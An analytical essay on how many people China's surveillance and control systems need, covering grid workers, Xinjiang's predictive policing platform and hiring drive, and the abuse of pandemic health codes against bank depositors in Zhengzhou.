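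Pei partly accepts the objection that technology now lets a few officers do what the Stasi could not. Pei told Cheung that when someone travels from Beijing to Shanghai and switches on a phone, the Shanghai police know where that person is, and that such technology makes the Chinese system much more powerful and effective than the Stasi. In November 2022, many people who protested against pandemic lockdowns wore masks and hoods to defeat facial recognition, but they brought their phones. The police used location data to identify who had been there and, according to Pei, visited every one of them.

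But technology does not explain why the political police are so few. Puyang had 40 officers in 1993, well before China had an advanced surveillance system. Phone tracking made an already small force more capable.

Pei also argues in his defence that outsiders know a lot about the equipment but little about how it is used. Most research on high-tech surveillance relies on procurement records, which show what the police bought. The same caution applies to newer work. *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), for example, describes a study of more than 300,000 procurement records by the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group in Washington. Pei expects foreign governments that buy Chinese equipment to gain less control from it than Beijing has, because they cannot import the Communist Party.

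### What it takes to watch someone

Grid workers do much of the routine work. Grid management divides neighbourhoods into units of about 1,000 residents, or some 300 households. Each unit is supposed to have a worker who patrols with a phone and reports problems through an app. The same worker may report broken traffic lights, illegal building work and the movements of a petitioner.

*Grid Management*, a 2021 article by Pei, describes the rules that the township of Chonggang, in Ningxia, issued in 2019. A grid worker there had to visit at least ten households a week and report at least one incident. Workers had to visit people on the township's priority list, such as drug users, petitioners and members of banned religious groups, at least once a week, and "key petitioners" every day. The township punished workers whose poor performance led to a collective petition or protest.

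Mrs Lin, the farmer who kept taking her land dispute to Beijing, would have had a grid worker at her door every morning. Before major holidays and political meetings, more people would have watched her. Some local authorities assign five people to watch one target on sensitive dates, such as the annual session of the national legislature. In Suzhou, grid workers also send the phone numbers and physical descriptions of key individuals to the city's Beijing office, which intercepts petitioners.

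The workload depends heavily on the kind of watching officials want. If listed people were spread evenly across China, each grid of 1,000 residents would have between five and nine of them. Visiting each one for half an hour a week would take a grid worker two and a half to four and a half hours, which is manageable. Assigning five watchers to everyone on the lists would take between 36.5 and 63.5 million people. If all two million police officers did nothing else and worked without a break, they could watch 400,000 people in this way, about 3 to 5 per cent of those listed. Officials can therefore assign five-person teams to only a few people, for a few days.

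Pei warns that a long economic slump could overwhelm the system if it drove another 1 per cent of the population to protest. That would add 14 million people and make the lists two to three times as long. Each grid would then have 15 to 19 people to watch. Weekly visits would take 7.5 to 9.5 hours a week, so a full-time worker could still make them. Daily visits would take that long every day, leaving no time for other work. Pei's warning is therefore most convincing where officials want to watch people closely or where a grid has no full-time worker.

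### Which tasks software can take over

Software is already good at locating people. *Going Xianzhong Mode* (Thornton 2025) reports that in 2023 the city of Nanchang sorted its listed residents into colour-coded groups, and its camera network scanned for the faces of those in the "red" group every half-hour. A grid worker who visits once a day cannot check on people that often. In Beijing's Haidian district, facial recognition software checks pedestrians against blacklists and alerts the officers responsible. Pei points out that people can evade these tools by wearing a mask or wrapping a phone in foil, but few can do that every day.

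Software can also sort reports, which matters because grid workers send in so many useless ones. Superiors judge them partly on how much they report, so some invent incidents or pad their totals with trivia. According to Pei's article, 90 per cent of rural reports are trivial or useless. A program that discarded most of these would save officials a lot of reading, but it would not improve the other 10 per cent.

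The same tools can monitor the watchers. Grid workers in Shanghai's Jing'an district wear wristbands that connect to sensors along their patrol routes. The wristbands reduce the agent problem by making patrols harder to skip, but they cannot show whether a worker learned anything.

Other tasks still need a person, such as taking Mrs Lin home from the railway station. An AI system could probably handle some of the persuasion by phone, and it could replace routine visits with calls, but calls wouldn't reveal things a visitor could see, like packed bags in the hall.

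Settling disputes is even harder, for reasons that have little to do with information. Thornton cites a study of nearly 50 local conflicts that grid workers and other security staff referred to a county mediation centre. Only 14 ended in an agreement, partly because none of the grid workers, stability maintenance staff or volunteer mediators had the powers of a judge or prosecutor. A program could draft a fair settlement in seconds but could not force the county to pay.

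The last of these tasks is judging what someone intends to do. Pei considers this the system's biggest limitation, because it monitors known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones. The lockdown protesters of 2022 were not on the lists, and neither cameras nor informants had singled them out in advance.

### The search for dangerous people after the Zhuhai attack

On 11 November 2024, a 62-year-old man drove a car into people exercising at a sports centre in Zhuhai, Guangdong province, killing at least 35. The police said he was unhappy with how his property was being divided in a divorce. China's leader, Xi Jinping, told local governments to control such risks at their source. The police ministry told them to follow the "Fengqiao experience", a Mao-era method in which residents watch and correct local troublemakers so that conflicts do not reach higher levels of government.

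Local governments now had to find people who had not yet done anything. Zhuhai looked for residents with "four no's and five losses". The four no's were no spouse, no child, no job or stable income, and no property. The five losses were failed investments, frustration in life, broken relationships, psychological imbalance and mental disorder.

Thornton reports that Canglang, a subdistrict of Suzhou, sent out 3,800 officials, police, grid workers and others, who registered 81,000 residents and found 83 people with "five losses", or one for every 46 searchers. Forty-eight of the 83 were listed because of failed investments and 15 because of a diagnosed mental disorder.

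Elsewhere, the work was much the same. Grid workers in a district of Jinan went door to door with auxiliary police and party activists, assessed people's mental health on the spot and confiscated knives and household chemicals. *China's lone wolf attacks pose challenge for Xi's security state* (BNN Bloomberg, 2024) reported that officials in Dingxi, in the north-west, visited the families of people who seemed to have lost hope in life. The Independent reported that local officials had promised to look into marital troubles and inheritance disputes.

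The police also launched a national winter operation meant to combine extra staff with better-connected technology, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Winter is Coming*. But in the local cases that Thornton describes, people did nearly all the searching by hand. Even Nanchang, with its half-hourly face scans, had mobilised 60,000 party members and 3,660 social workers the year before. The authorities there used the cameras to follow people they had already classified as dangerous.

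Software could have drawn up a list of candidates faster, since court, bank and hospital records contain some of the same information. Its main difficulty would be that attacks are rare. If one resident in 1,000 fitted the description, as in Canglang, a national list would contain about 1.4 million people. Thornton cites a count of 17 mass attacks in 2024. Even if the list had included every attacker, only about one person in 80,000 on it would have carried out an attack that year. A better program might shorten the list, but it would have few cases to learn from, and officials would still have to decide what to do about very many harmless people.

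People on the list may also resent being on it. Thornton argues that the screening stigmatises people who are already isolated and may make matters worse. In a 2018 national survey, close neighbourhood policing was associated with lower trust in local political institutions and could make people feel less safe. The survey came years before the Zhuhai screening, so it is only indirect evidence that screening adds to people's grievances. Still, a police visit to check for knives is unlikely to ease the grievance of someone who has lost his savings.

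### Who pays the grid workers

Full staffing would take about 1.4 million grid workers, one for every 1,000 people. Pei calculated in 2021 that at 3,000 yuan a month each, they would cost 50.4 billion yuan a year, about 4 per cent of what local governments spent on public security. Although that share is small, the central government provided no dedicated money, and poorer places could not raise it themselves.

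Many of them gave existing staff a new title instead. By 2020, Jiangsu, Zhejiang, Shandong, Guangdong and Hebei together claimed about 1.2 million grid workers, which would nearly meet the whole country's needs. But in Dazhou, a city in Sichuan, only 3 per cent of grid workers were paid full-time staff. *The grid management system in contemporary China* (Mittelstaedt, 2021) likewise argues that the grids extend existing local structures.

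Local finances have since worsened. Thornton reports that some grid workers have gone unpaid for six months or more, and that Guangdong and Shandong merged police stations in 2023 because of debt. Security spending grew by just over 3 per cent that year, the slowest rate under Xi outside the pandemic. Local governments have turned to people who cost even less. Some recruit food delivery drivers as "mobile micro grid-workers" in exchange for free food and drink, and others take unemployed graduates as unpaid interns. In 2023 the police announced plans for 18,000 volunteer security organisations with 23.18 million members.

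So when money ran short, these governments looked for cheaper people instead of replacing people with software. In one district of Quanzhou in the mid-2010s, a full-time grid worker cost 36,000 yuan a year, including benefits and equipment, so a program that replaced one could pay for itself. Replacing a delivery driver who reports on customers in exchange for free drinks would save almost nothing, and Pei expects the technology to cost more over time because of maintenance. The software would have to do the job better to be worth buying, which should not be difficult if the driver has no training and little interest in reporting.

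AI is nevertheless entering this work, mostly in services to residents. Luoyang has trained several large models on millions of past requests to its public hotline, and uses them to sort new requests and send them to the right office. The city told China City News in 2026 that the models were more than 80 per cent accurate after human review. Some of its districts also use "micro-grids" to look for problems in individual buildings. People's Daily's *China harnesses AI to improve grassroots governance* (2026) describes an AI agent, developed with a Shanghai subdistrict, that answers residents' spoken questions and includes a security map. These systems save clerical work, but neither account reports a cut in the number of grid workers.

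There is also some evidence that it helps to keep workers whom residents know. Liu, Li and Qiao (2026) analysed monthly data from 456 subdistricts and towns in five Chinese cities between 2021 and 2023. Where grid workers and residents were socially closer, residents reported more safety hazards and their reports were better. Training and digital platforms also helped, so the technology worked alongside personal contact. However, the study covered safety hazards, which most people are glad to have fixed, and residents may be less forthcoming when a grid worker asks where a listed neighbour has gone.

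## Xinjiang: predictive policing with mass police recruitment

Xinjiang, in the far north-west, is where Chinese authorities have relied most heavily on software to decide whom to suspect. Yet the region advertised more security jobs in the year from August 2016 than in the previous ten years. If such software replaced police officers, the saving should have been largest there.

About 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live in Xinjiang. After riots in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2009 and several deadly attacks in 2013 and 2014, the government declared a campaign against terrorism, separatism and extremism. Chen Quanguo, who had run Tibet for five years, became Xinjiang's party secretary in August 2016. Under Chen, the authorities put up to a million people, and perhaps more, in "political education" camps without trial.

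### How the platform makes work for officers

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform is a computer system that gathers records about Xinjiang's residents and sends officials the names of people it classifies as suspicious. A subsidiary of a state-owned military contractor supplied it. Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression* gives the most detailed account of how it works. The organisation obtained a copy of the phone app that police use to access the platform, and a Berlin security company reverse-engineered it.

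The platform draws data from street cameras, checkpoints, the entrances of housing compounds, and devices that record which phones are nearby. It also uses records of parcels, electricity use and petrol purchases, for which drivers must swipe their identity cards. Officials add what they learn on home visits, such as a resident's blood type or the colour of the family car. The platform links all of this to each person's identity number.

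Most of the rules the app uses to flag people are simple conditions of the form "if a, then b". They flag someone who uses more electricity than normal, stays abroad too long or has a phone that drops off the network. They also flag people for what others do, such as a relative getting a new phone number. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system might be less sophisticated than the authorities had advertised. But the group could examine only the app, in a version from November 2017, so the central system may do more.

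The third step is an "investigative mission", which the platform sends to an officer's phone. If a man borrows his sister's car and fills the tank, the platform detects that the buyer is not the registered owner, and an officer has to find out why. The officer picks a reason from a menu, such as a loan within the family, and reports whether the matter looks suspicious. For high electricity use, the menu includes new appliances and home renovation. A computer can detect a mismatch like the one over the car instantly, but it may take an officer an afternoon to find the explanation.

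Some of these visits made up for gaps in the data. When a person's phone or identity card disappeared from the records, officers had to find out whether they had left Xinjiang. A platform connected to police databases in other provinces would presumably have shown this. Better links between databases could therefore reduce the number of visits, even if the rules stayed the same.

### One week in southern Xinjiang

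From 19 to 25 June 2017, the platform sent local governments in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 people it had flagged as suspicious, according to the Xinjiang Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). The bulletin is one of the China Cables, leaked party documents published in 2019 by ICIJ, an international network of investigative journalists.

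| What officials did | People | Share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| "Temporarily unable" to detain | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Detained on criminal grounds | 706 | 3% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 2% |

The bulletin has small errors, and its figures for the four prefectures add up to 200 more than the stated total. But it clearly shows that officials detained two-thirds of the people on the list. It gives no figure for people they cleared, and the phrase "temporarily unable" suggests that they meant to detain many of the others later.

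By a rough calculation, most of the labour would have gone into guarding detainees rather than checking the people on the list. If two officers spent three hours on each person, the checks would have occupied about 2,900 officers for a 50-hour week, far short of 100,000 jobs. The 15,683 people sent to the camps needed guards for as long as they stayed there. With one member of staff for every 20 detainees, that week's list would have required almost 800 staff, and each similar week would have required 800 more. A million detainees would need 50,000. These staffing ratios are assumptions, but the authorities did need more people. In a 2018 speech published by ChinaFile, an online magazine about China, the minister of public security pointed to Xi Jinping's support for spending on more detention facilities and staff.

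Cases that officials could not resolve also created work. Regional leaders reported that some people on the list had moved away, some phones were not in their users' names, and some identity documents belonged to dead people. The Xinjiang Party Committee called people who were difficult to check "hidden dangers in hidden dangers" and ordered searches for them in both the places they had left and the places they had moved to. It also told local forces to go into households and enter unreliable people into the platform, which would then issue warnings about them.

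The checks could produce more flags, because the app classes people as "problematic" if the platform monitors one of their relatives. If each of the 2,096 people newly under surveillance had three relatives whom officers had not yet checked, they would have had another 6,288 people to investigate.

Finding suspects took very little effort by comparison. The Xinjiang Party Committee's *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), dated four days earlier, listed at least 4,122 people who had opened and closed accounts three or more times with the same identity card. A simple database search could produce such a list. Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, wrote on the bulletin that local party secretaries should arrange checks.

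### The hiring drive

Adrian Zenz and James Leibold, two scholars of China's ethnic policy, found that Xinjiang advertised 100,680 security jobs in Chen's first twelve months, compared with 64,505 between 2006 and the summer of 2016. In the first nine months of 2017, Xinjiang advertised about 40 times as many assistant police jobs per resident as Guangdong. Excerpts from their study appear in testimony to the US Congress by Zenz (2018), in *China's Repression and Internment of Uyghurs*.

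Assistant police, who work on contract and need less education than regular officers, made up 86 per cent of the new positions. Most were for "convenience police stations", small posts that stood every 300 to 500 metres in the centres of Urumqi and Kashgar. By March 2017 the region had built or renovated about 7,300 of them. Their staff patrolled the streets, ran checkpoints and searched phones. The checkpoints supplied data to the platform, which flagged people for checkpoint staff to stop, so the platform needed staff both to collect information and to act on it.

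Urumqi had more than 160,000 cameras by 2016 and 1,000 people to monitor them around the clock. With three shifts a day, each person on duty would have had to watch about 480 cameras. Software could save a great deal of labour in this monitoring. But the city also had an estimated 86,000 people, including police and volunteers, working in its 6,281 neighbourhood grids, or almost 14 per grid instead of the usual one.

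Starting in 2014, Xinjiang also sent 200,000 cadres from government offices, state firms and public institutions to visit and watch residents. The job advertisements do not include these cadres. From October 2016, a related campaign called "Becoming Family" required officials to stay regularly in Muslim homes, where they also collected data for the platform. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that families could refuse. The officials' own employers presumably kept paying them. If so, the security budget understates the campaign's cost.

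Even with this effort, the authorities ran short of recruits. Zenz and Leibold's *Chen Quanguo* (China Brief, 2017) reports that a sample of recruitment drives for assistant police filled 86 per cent of positions in 2016 but only 63 per cent in 2017, and some drives for the new stations filled about 40 per cent. At the overall rate of 70 per cent, the 100,680 advertised positions would have produced about 70,000 recruits. Zenz estimates that Xinjiang had about 113,000 police in 2017, more than twice as many per resident as in China as a whole. This estimate is rough because it depends on an assumed hiring rate and a guess at the size of the force ten years earlier.

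The authorities raised pay to attract applicants. Assistant police jobs in 2017 offered an average of 4,700 yuan a month, about 50 percent more than people earned in the region's smaller private businesses in 2015. Several of Zenz's sources said that superiors threatened to send some minority officers to the camps if they tried to resign, and one assistant policeman described such a threat on a legal advice website. The accounts are few, but they suggest that Xinjiang had reached its manpower limit and that some superiors tried to coerce staff into staying.

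The platform added to the demand for staff, but its share of this recruitment is unknown. Chen had already built over 700 convenience police stations in Tibet, where the authorities advertised 12,313 police jobs between 2011 and 2016. He would probably have recruited heavily in Xinjiang even with much worse software. *Securitizing Xinjiang* (Zenz and Leibold, 2019) also argues that the jobs were themselves a way to keep order, because they gave poor Uyghurs an income and set them to police their own people.

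Beraja and colleagues found that police departments in the rest of China hired slightly fewer people after buying facial recognition. The most likely reason for the difference is that the authorities in Xinjiang treated a very large part of the population as suspects and detained most of the people on the one list for which figures exist. A police force that buys cameras to find a few wanted people has much less to do after each match.

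### Why officials had little reason to clear anyone

The app helps supervisors deal with the agent problem by scoring officials on their tasks and recording their location when they file a report. Human Rights Watch quotes an official lamenting that colleagues had worked until their eyes were red. Minority officials had particular reason to comply, since the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal during the campaign.

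Despite this pressure, regional leaders complained in Bulletin No. 14 that local staff were ignoring difficult cases or handling them poorly. Scoring could make officials complete more tasks without making their judgements fair. An official who cleared someone risked blame if that person later caused trouble, while the campaign's rules encouraged detention, with official documents stating that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken". Stability targets had a similar effect on county officials elsewhere in China.

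### The government's account

The Chinese government rejects this description of the camps. In a statement that ICIJ published, it called them vocational training centres, said trainees could go home regularly, and denied that documents about "detention camps" existed. Linguists and other experts had judged the leaked documents authentic. The government also said Xinjiang had become much safer and that tourism had grown by 40 per cent in a year.

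The region's budgets also contradict the official account. In China Brief's *Xinjiang's Re-Education and Securitization Campaign* (2018), Zenz shows that spending on vocational education fell in 2017. Spending on prisons doubled, while spending on prosecutors barely rose and that on courts fell. Zenz is a strong critic of the policy and the source of most of the figures on recruitment and detention spending, but he took them from official job notices and budgets.

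The authorities have also claimed that their systems target terrorists "with precision". In a 2019 white paper, the government said that Xinjiang had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists since 2014. The platform flagged almost twice that many people in one week in only four prefectures. A Human Rights Watch analysis of a leaked list of detainees from Aksu prefecture strongly suggests that the authorities detained most of the people the platform had flagged for lawful, non-violent behaviour. With false alarms on this scale, much of the labour did nothing to prevent violence.

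Some evidence suggests that Xinjiang became safer. Zenz and Leibold knew of no major attack between September 2015 and September 2017, when their article was published. But the lull began almost a year before Chen arrived, so his measures cannot explain all of it, and tight limits on reporting make any count uncertain. Grievances are even harder to measure, because complaining was dangerous. Zenz and Leibold's interviewees said that both Uyghurs and Han, China's majority ethnic group, disliked Chen's measures, and that some Han wanted to leave. There were too few interviews to show how common these feelings were.

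### Did control become cheaper later?

Control in Xinjiang may have cost a lot to set up but less to maintain. Human Rights Watch interviewed a man it calls Alim, who had spent several weeks in police detention. After his release, he set off an alarm when he entered a shopping mall, and police told him to avoid public places. He set off another at a checkpoint on the way back from a water park. He then stayed home for weeks, without a guard, because he feared another alarm.

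Much of the extra money also went on buildings. Xinjiang's domestic security spending rose 92.8 per cent, from 30.05 billion yuan in 2016 to 57.95 billion in 2017, according to China Brief's *China's Domestic Security Spending* (2018). Five budget categories, which included nearly all the construction of security facilities, rose by almost 20 billion yuan. In the county accounts that Zenz examined, construction and other capital spending made up about 70 per cent of the two largest categories. If that share held for all five across the region, about 14 billion yuan, or half the total increase, went on construction and equipment. By comparison, 70,000 recruits on 4,700 yuan a month would cost about 3.9 billion yuan a year.

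Xinjiang's security spending fell from a peak of 57.6 billion yuan in 2017 to 43.0 billion in 2021, according to Ministry of Finance figures in CEIC's *China Local Government*. If Xinjiang had only finished building and kept everything else, spending should have fallen to about 44 billion. The end of construction could therefore account for roughly the whole fall, and there is little sign of a large saving on staff. The match may be partly luck, because rising wages could have offset the savings from a cut in staff, and a national reorganisation in 2018 moved firefighting out of the security budget, which would look like a saving.

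The China Project's *How China controls Xinjiang* cites an Associated Press report that the authorities had scaled back visible signs of the police state, and infers that they thought they had achieved stability. Some of the savings may therefore have been real. But the 2021 budget was 43 per cent larger than in 2016, and spending rose by a fifth to 51.6 billion in 2022, though pandemic lockdowns may explain part of that rise. The police also continued to make mass arrests. Radio Free Asia's *Authorities in Xinjiang increased detentions of Uyghurs before party congress* reported that they detained hundreds of people in the month before the party's national congress in October 2022.

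Later evidence is thinner, but it doesn't suggest that control is cheap. In January 2026 the Xinjiang Department of Finance's *关于2025年自治区预算执行情况和2026年自治区预算草案的报告* (2026) gave no separate figure for public security. It listed social stability among the areas where spending needs tend to rise and are hard to cut. It described spending on staff outside the regular government payroll the same way, though this group can include many other contract workers as well as assistant police.

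The whole country could not easily copy Xinjiang. At the region's 2017 rate of 2,417 yuan per resident, security spending nationwide would have been about 3.4 trillion yuan that year instead of 1.24 trillion. Xinjiang could afford it because Beijing pays much of the region's bills. In 2025 the region raised 266 billion yuan of its own, received 398 billion from the central government, and spent 662 billion. The Xinjiang Department of Finance credits social stability for part of the fast growth in the region's own revenue, but warns that it will be difficult for central transfers to keep growing at a faster rate.

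## Health codes in the pandemic and the officials who misused them

Xinjiang's platform covered one region, and officers had to decide what to do about the people it flagged. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese cities introduced an app that gave almost every smartphone user a green, yellow or red code, and the colour determined whether that person could board a train or enter a shop. The health code was probably the closest China has come to automating a decision about its whole population. Enforcing it still took millions of workers, and in June 2022 a few officials in one city used it to obstruct a protest over frozen savings.

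### How the health code worked

Thornton's *Grid Meets Web* traces one of the first health codes to 4 February 2020, when officials in a district of Hangzhou met engineers from Alibaba and other companies. The engineers had a version ready the next day and then tested it on employees of local technology firms. Alibaba and Tencent soon offered health codes through Alipay and WeChat, the payment and messaging apps that most Chinese people already used. According to *COVID-19 and Health Code*, a 2020 paper, the codes had at least 900 million users in more than 300 cities. Liu's *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (2021) puts the number of Chinese people with internet-connected phones in 2019 at 897 million, so the codes reached nearly everyone who could use them.

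The software combined three kinds of data. Users entered their names, identity numbers and any symptoms. Phone networks, public transport and QR codes at entrances supplied records of their movements. Local governments added information such as test results and the locations of confirmed cases. People with green codes could move freely, while a yellow code generally meant a week of isolation and a red code two weeks of quarantine.

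Local governments could change the rules behind the colours. In Suzhou, officials had Alibaba's engineers modify the algorithm to track "key populations" in different parts of the city. Thornton also cites a Chinese news outlet that looked at 98 jurisdictions and could not find clear rules for what turned a code yellow. This made it hard for residents to tell an error from a deliberate change. A student in Tianjin told Liu that his code had turned red in March 2020 although he had not been anywhere risky. The helpline could not explain it, and at two in the morning the code turned green again.

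A red code had no effect unless someone looked at it, so guards, shop staff and community workers stood at entrances and checked phones. One community worker had to fence off an old housing estate to make residents pass a checkpoint, but people kept breaking the fence or jumping over it.

The checks were often lax. Liu and two assistants interviewed 38 people in the spring of 2020, including a documentary director who had travelled to more than ten cities. He said that at 95 per cent of the places he visited, nobody checked whether he had scanned the code at the entrance. Other people showed old screenshots, and a guard in Shanghai let people through if they spoke the local dialect. Some officials, however, refused to accept green codes. A journalist who had spent the Wuhan lockdown in a nearby city had to stay at home for two more weeks after his code turned green. The interviewees were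 mostly young and came partly through personal contacts, so the interviews do not establish how common any of this was. But they describe both sides of the agent problem, since some enforcers did less than the software required and others did more.

### The workforce behind the colours

Cities needed more labour once they tied the codes to frequent testing. According to Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen's *Red, Yellow, Green*, a green code turned yellow automatically if a resident went a few days without a valid negative test. Software could change the codes of a whole city at no extra cost, but someone had to swab each resident's throat. When Shanghai tested all of its 25 million people on 4 April 2022, more than 38,000 health workers came from around the country to help, according to Global Times' *Shanghai completes city-wide COVID sampling for 25 million residents* (2022). The city therefore had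 about one visiting health worker for every 660 residents, in addition to its own staff.

There is no exact national figure for the workforce. Liang, in *Millions of people worked in China's mass testing system*, counts millions of people in mass testing, including medical staff, laboratory technicians, guards and temporary workers. Zheng, in *On China's Covid front lines, an army of 'big whites' stands ready*, also counts millions of community officials who enforced the rules, and the two groups must overlap. Some enforcers were migrant workers with no medical training. One told Michigan Public (2022) that the other volunteers who trained him were not health professionals either.

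Local figures show the burden more clearly. Quzhou, a city of about two million people in Zhejiang, had around 20,000 grid workers in 2022, or one for every 100 residents, according to Sixth Tone's *Meet the Grassroots Officials on the Front Lines of COVID Zero*. That is ten times the usual standard, though the total includes temporary workers on stipends of about 1,000 yuan a month. Wang Rui, a full-time grid worker there, earned around 4,000 yuan and managed 40 volunteers. In one Shanghai housing compound, two employees were responsible for 530 households during the lockdown. One lived in the compound for nearly two weeks, then resigned.

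Shanghai had been the model for precise, data-driven control. *Maintainers of Stability* (Chen, Sun and Lindtner, 2023) reports that in January 2022 the city narrowed one risk zone to a milk tea shop of 20 square metres. A few months later, cases were rising too fast for the system. Test results arrived late, so the codes no longer showed who had recently been exposed, and people in the same quarantine site had codes of different colours. Volunteers went door to door to collect and correct the data by hand. Yang (2023) also concludes that the lockdown exposed severe limits in the city's precision approach.

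The technology saved the most labour when there were few cases, because officials could use software to identify the contacts of those infected and avoid locking down everyone else. When there were thousands of infections, the alerts created more work than the staff could do, much as the lists in Xinjiang had.

A similar system used purely for political control might need even more staff. Pei told Parete (2024), in *China's Sentinel State*, that about half the population probably followed the pandemic rules because they did not want to get sick. A system that kept petitioners at home could not count on them to cooperate.

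### What local governments spent

At least 20 of China's 31 provincial-level governments disclosed their pandemic spending for 2022, which totaled 352 billion yuan, according to *Chinese provinces spent at least $51.6 billion on COVID curbs in 2022* (Zhang and Woo, Reuters, 2023). That is more than a quarter of what the whole country spent on public security in 2017. Guangdong spent 71 billion yuan, more than twice as much as in 2020, and Jiangsu spent 42.3 billion, 28 times as much as in 2021.

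Much of this money would have been spent on public health under any policy, since the totals include vaccines and medical care. Spending on testing is a closer measure of what the codes cost to run. The South China Morning Post's *How zero-Covid was a costly lesson for China's local governments* cites a brokerage's estimate that 83 million tests a day would cost at least 215 million yuan. At 2.6 yuan per test, that adds up to 46 billion yuan from June to December. Guangzhou alone built temporary hospitals and quarantine centres with nearly 68,000 beds, weeks before the policy ended.

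These figures leave out the cost of lost business and the wages of many people, such as shop guards, who were already on other employers' payrolls. *Broke But Not (Yet) Bankrupt*, an essay on local government finance, argues that the lockdowns of 2022 worsened a slump that had begun with the collapse of the property market. So although the software was cheap, the system of control it had become part of was very expensive.

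### The red codes in Zhengzhou

In April 2022, customers of four rural banks in Henan province found they could not withdraw their savings. The banks said they were upgrading their systems, but police were already investigating the banks' owner on suspicion of taking deposits illegally. The banks had allegedly attracted customers by paying much higher interest rates than the big state banks. In late May, depositors protested outside the banking regulator's office in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, and some planned to gather in the city again on 13 June.

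When depositors arrived at Zhengzhou's railway station that day and scanned the QR code at the exit, their health codes turned red and they could not leave the station. Bloomberg (2022) reported that the city had no COVID risk areas at the time. One depositor told the state-run newspaper Global Times that her code had turned red after she scanned a Zhengzhou QR code at home in another city. Depositors had been sharing a station's code in a chat group.

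Investigators later found that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that only 446 of them had come to Henan and scanned a code there. The other 871 were outside the province. Scanning shared QR codes would explain how their health codes turned red.

The depositors posted screenshots and complained to journalists. By Tuesday the provincial health commission had acknowledged the complaints, and even Hu Xijin, a prominent nationalist commentator, warned that such misuse could damage the legitimacy of the campaign against COVID. Zhengzhou's discipline inspectors announced an investigation on Friday and published their findings the following Wednesday.

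They blamed the decision on Feng Xianbin, the executive deputy head of Zhengzhou's political-legal committee, and Zhang Linlin, who led the city's Communist Youth League. Both also held posts at the city's epidemic control centre. According to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code*, the two had acted "without authorization", and three others had carried out the order: a stability maintenance official, an official who managed the codes and a deputy manager of a local data company.

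Of the five officials disciplined, Feng lost his party and government posts, Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits. Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* reported that legal experts noted that liability for invading the depositors' privacy remained unresolved. By August 2024, Zhang was party chief of Zhengzhou's culture and tourism bureau, a post at her old rank, according to Bloomberg's *China's Promotion of Disgraced Covid Official Sparks Backlash* (2024).

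After the penalties, *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan's Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again* (Feng, 2022) reported new cases of codes turning red on 8 July 2022, and an official on the city's hotline said the authorities had received such reports. That month, several thousand depositors gathered outside the Zhengzhou branch of the central bank. Police and men in white shirts beat many of them, and dozens went to hospital. The health codes had kept some people away, but breaking up a crowd of that size still took men on the street.

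### How few people the abuse required

The 2011 bus to Hunan carried eighteen escorts for eleven petitioners. At that ratio, escorting the 446 depositors who came to Henan would have taken about 730 people. Five people in Zhengzhou used health codes to block all 446, along with another 871 depositors elsewhere.

The comparison makes the technology look better than it was, because the health code worked only where guards were already checking phones. But those guards were there to control a disease, and they didn't need to know about the protest or agree to help stop it. A red code looked the same to them whether its holder had been near an infected person or had money in one of the banks at the center of the protest.

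When an official needs 730 escorts, some of them may refuse, take bribes or talk to a reporter. Feng and Zhang needed the cooperation of only three people. The software therefore reduced the risk from their subordinates, but it also made officials like them a bigger problem for Beijing, because they could quickly use a national health measure for a purpose that embarrassed the central government.

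They probably wanted to prevent a protest in the provincial capital, which would have counted against Feng's committee because it was responsible for order in Zhengzhou. The finding that the two acted on their own came from the city's inspectors, who had an obvious reason not to look higher up. If more senior officials did know, the case would be less an example of disobedience than of officials doing what the system's targets encourage.

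### Whether digital records restrain officials

Technology arguably also makes such abuse easier to uncover. In Zhengzhou, investigators had an exact count of the victims within days because each change to a code's colour left a record, whereas no one has an exact count of the petitioners whom local governments have locked in guesthouses. The victims also had evidence, since their phones showed a red code in a city without an outbreak.

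Central leaders could in principle check such records routinely. A program could list every red code whose holder had no positive test, no infected contact and no visit to a risk area, and it would probably have found the depositors on the first afternoon. Checking the conduct of hundreds of guards in the old way would take a team of inspectors, and the guards could agree on what to tell them.

In practice, complaints from the public started the investigation, and more complaints followed a few weeks after it ended. Beijing would also have had difficulty running such a check because cities had built separate systems. By the end of March 2020, users could reach only seven provincial codes through the national platform's WeChat program. Qi Tongjun, a data official in Hangzhou whom Thornton cites, said that local departments did not want to share their data because the data gave them power.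 An audit would also miss officials who entered a false reason for changing a code, such as contact with an infected person.

Supervision also costs money. Taisu Zhang, a law professor at Yale, told Batke in a ChinaFile interview that for every dollar the government puts into local capacity, higher levels must spend at least one more, and possibly two, to monitor how it is used. This is a rough estimate, and automatic audits might lower it. An and Zhang (2024) show in *Pandemic State-Building* that until 2019 the central leadership hesitated to give more power to subdistricts and neighbourhood organisations, partly because it feared they would abuse it. The pandemic overcame that hesitation, and many of the new powers were written to remain in force after the pandemic ended.

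It is less clear whether superiors would act on what an audit found. Yu Jianrong argued in 2010 that they felt forced to forgive illegal acts that kept the peace. Zhang Linlin's return to her old rank may have more to do with how the party treats disgraced officials in general than with this pressure. Caixin's *Career Rehabilitation of Punished Chinese Officials Raises Eyebrows* (2024) describes a number of similar comebacks.

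### The protests of November 2022

By late 2022 the pandemic controls had become a major grievance. In a survey published in 2020, over 90 per cent of nearly 6,000 respondents expressed high confidence in the health codes. Since then, people had seen data leaks, long lockdowns and cases like that of a woman in Xi'an whose baby died after a hospital refused to admit her without a COVID test result. In the last week of November 2022, crowds in several cities demanded an end to lockdowns, and some called for political freedoms. AFP's *China police deploy high-tech tools to crush protests* (2022) described the scale of the unrest as unseen in decades.

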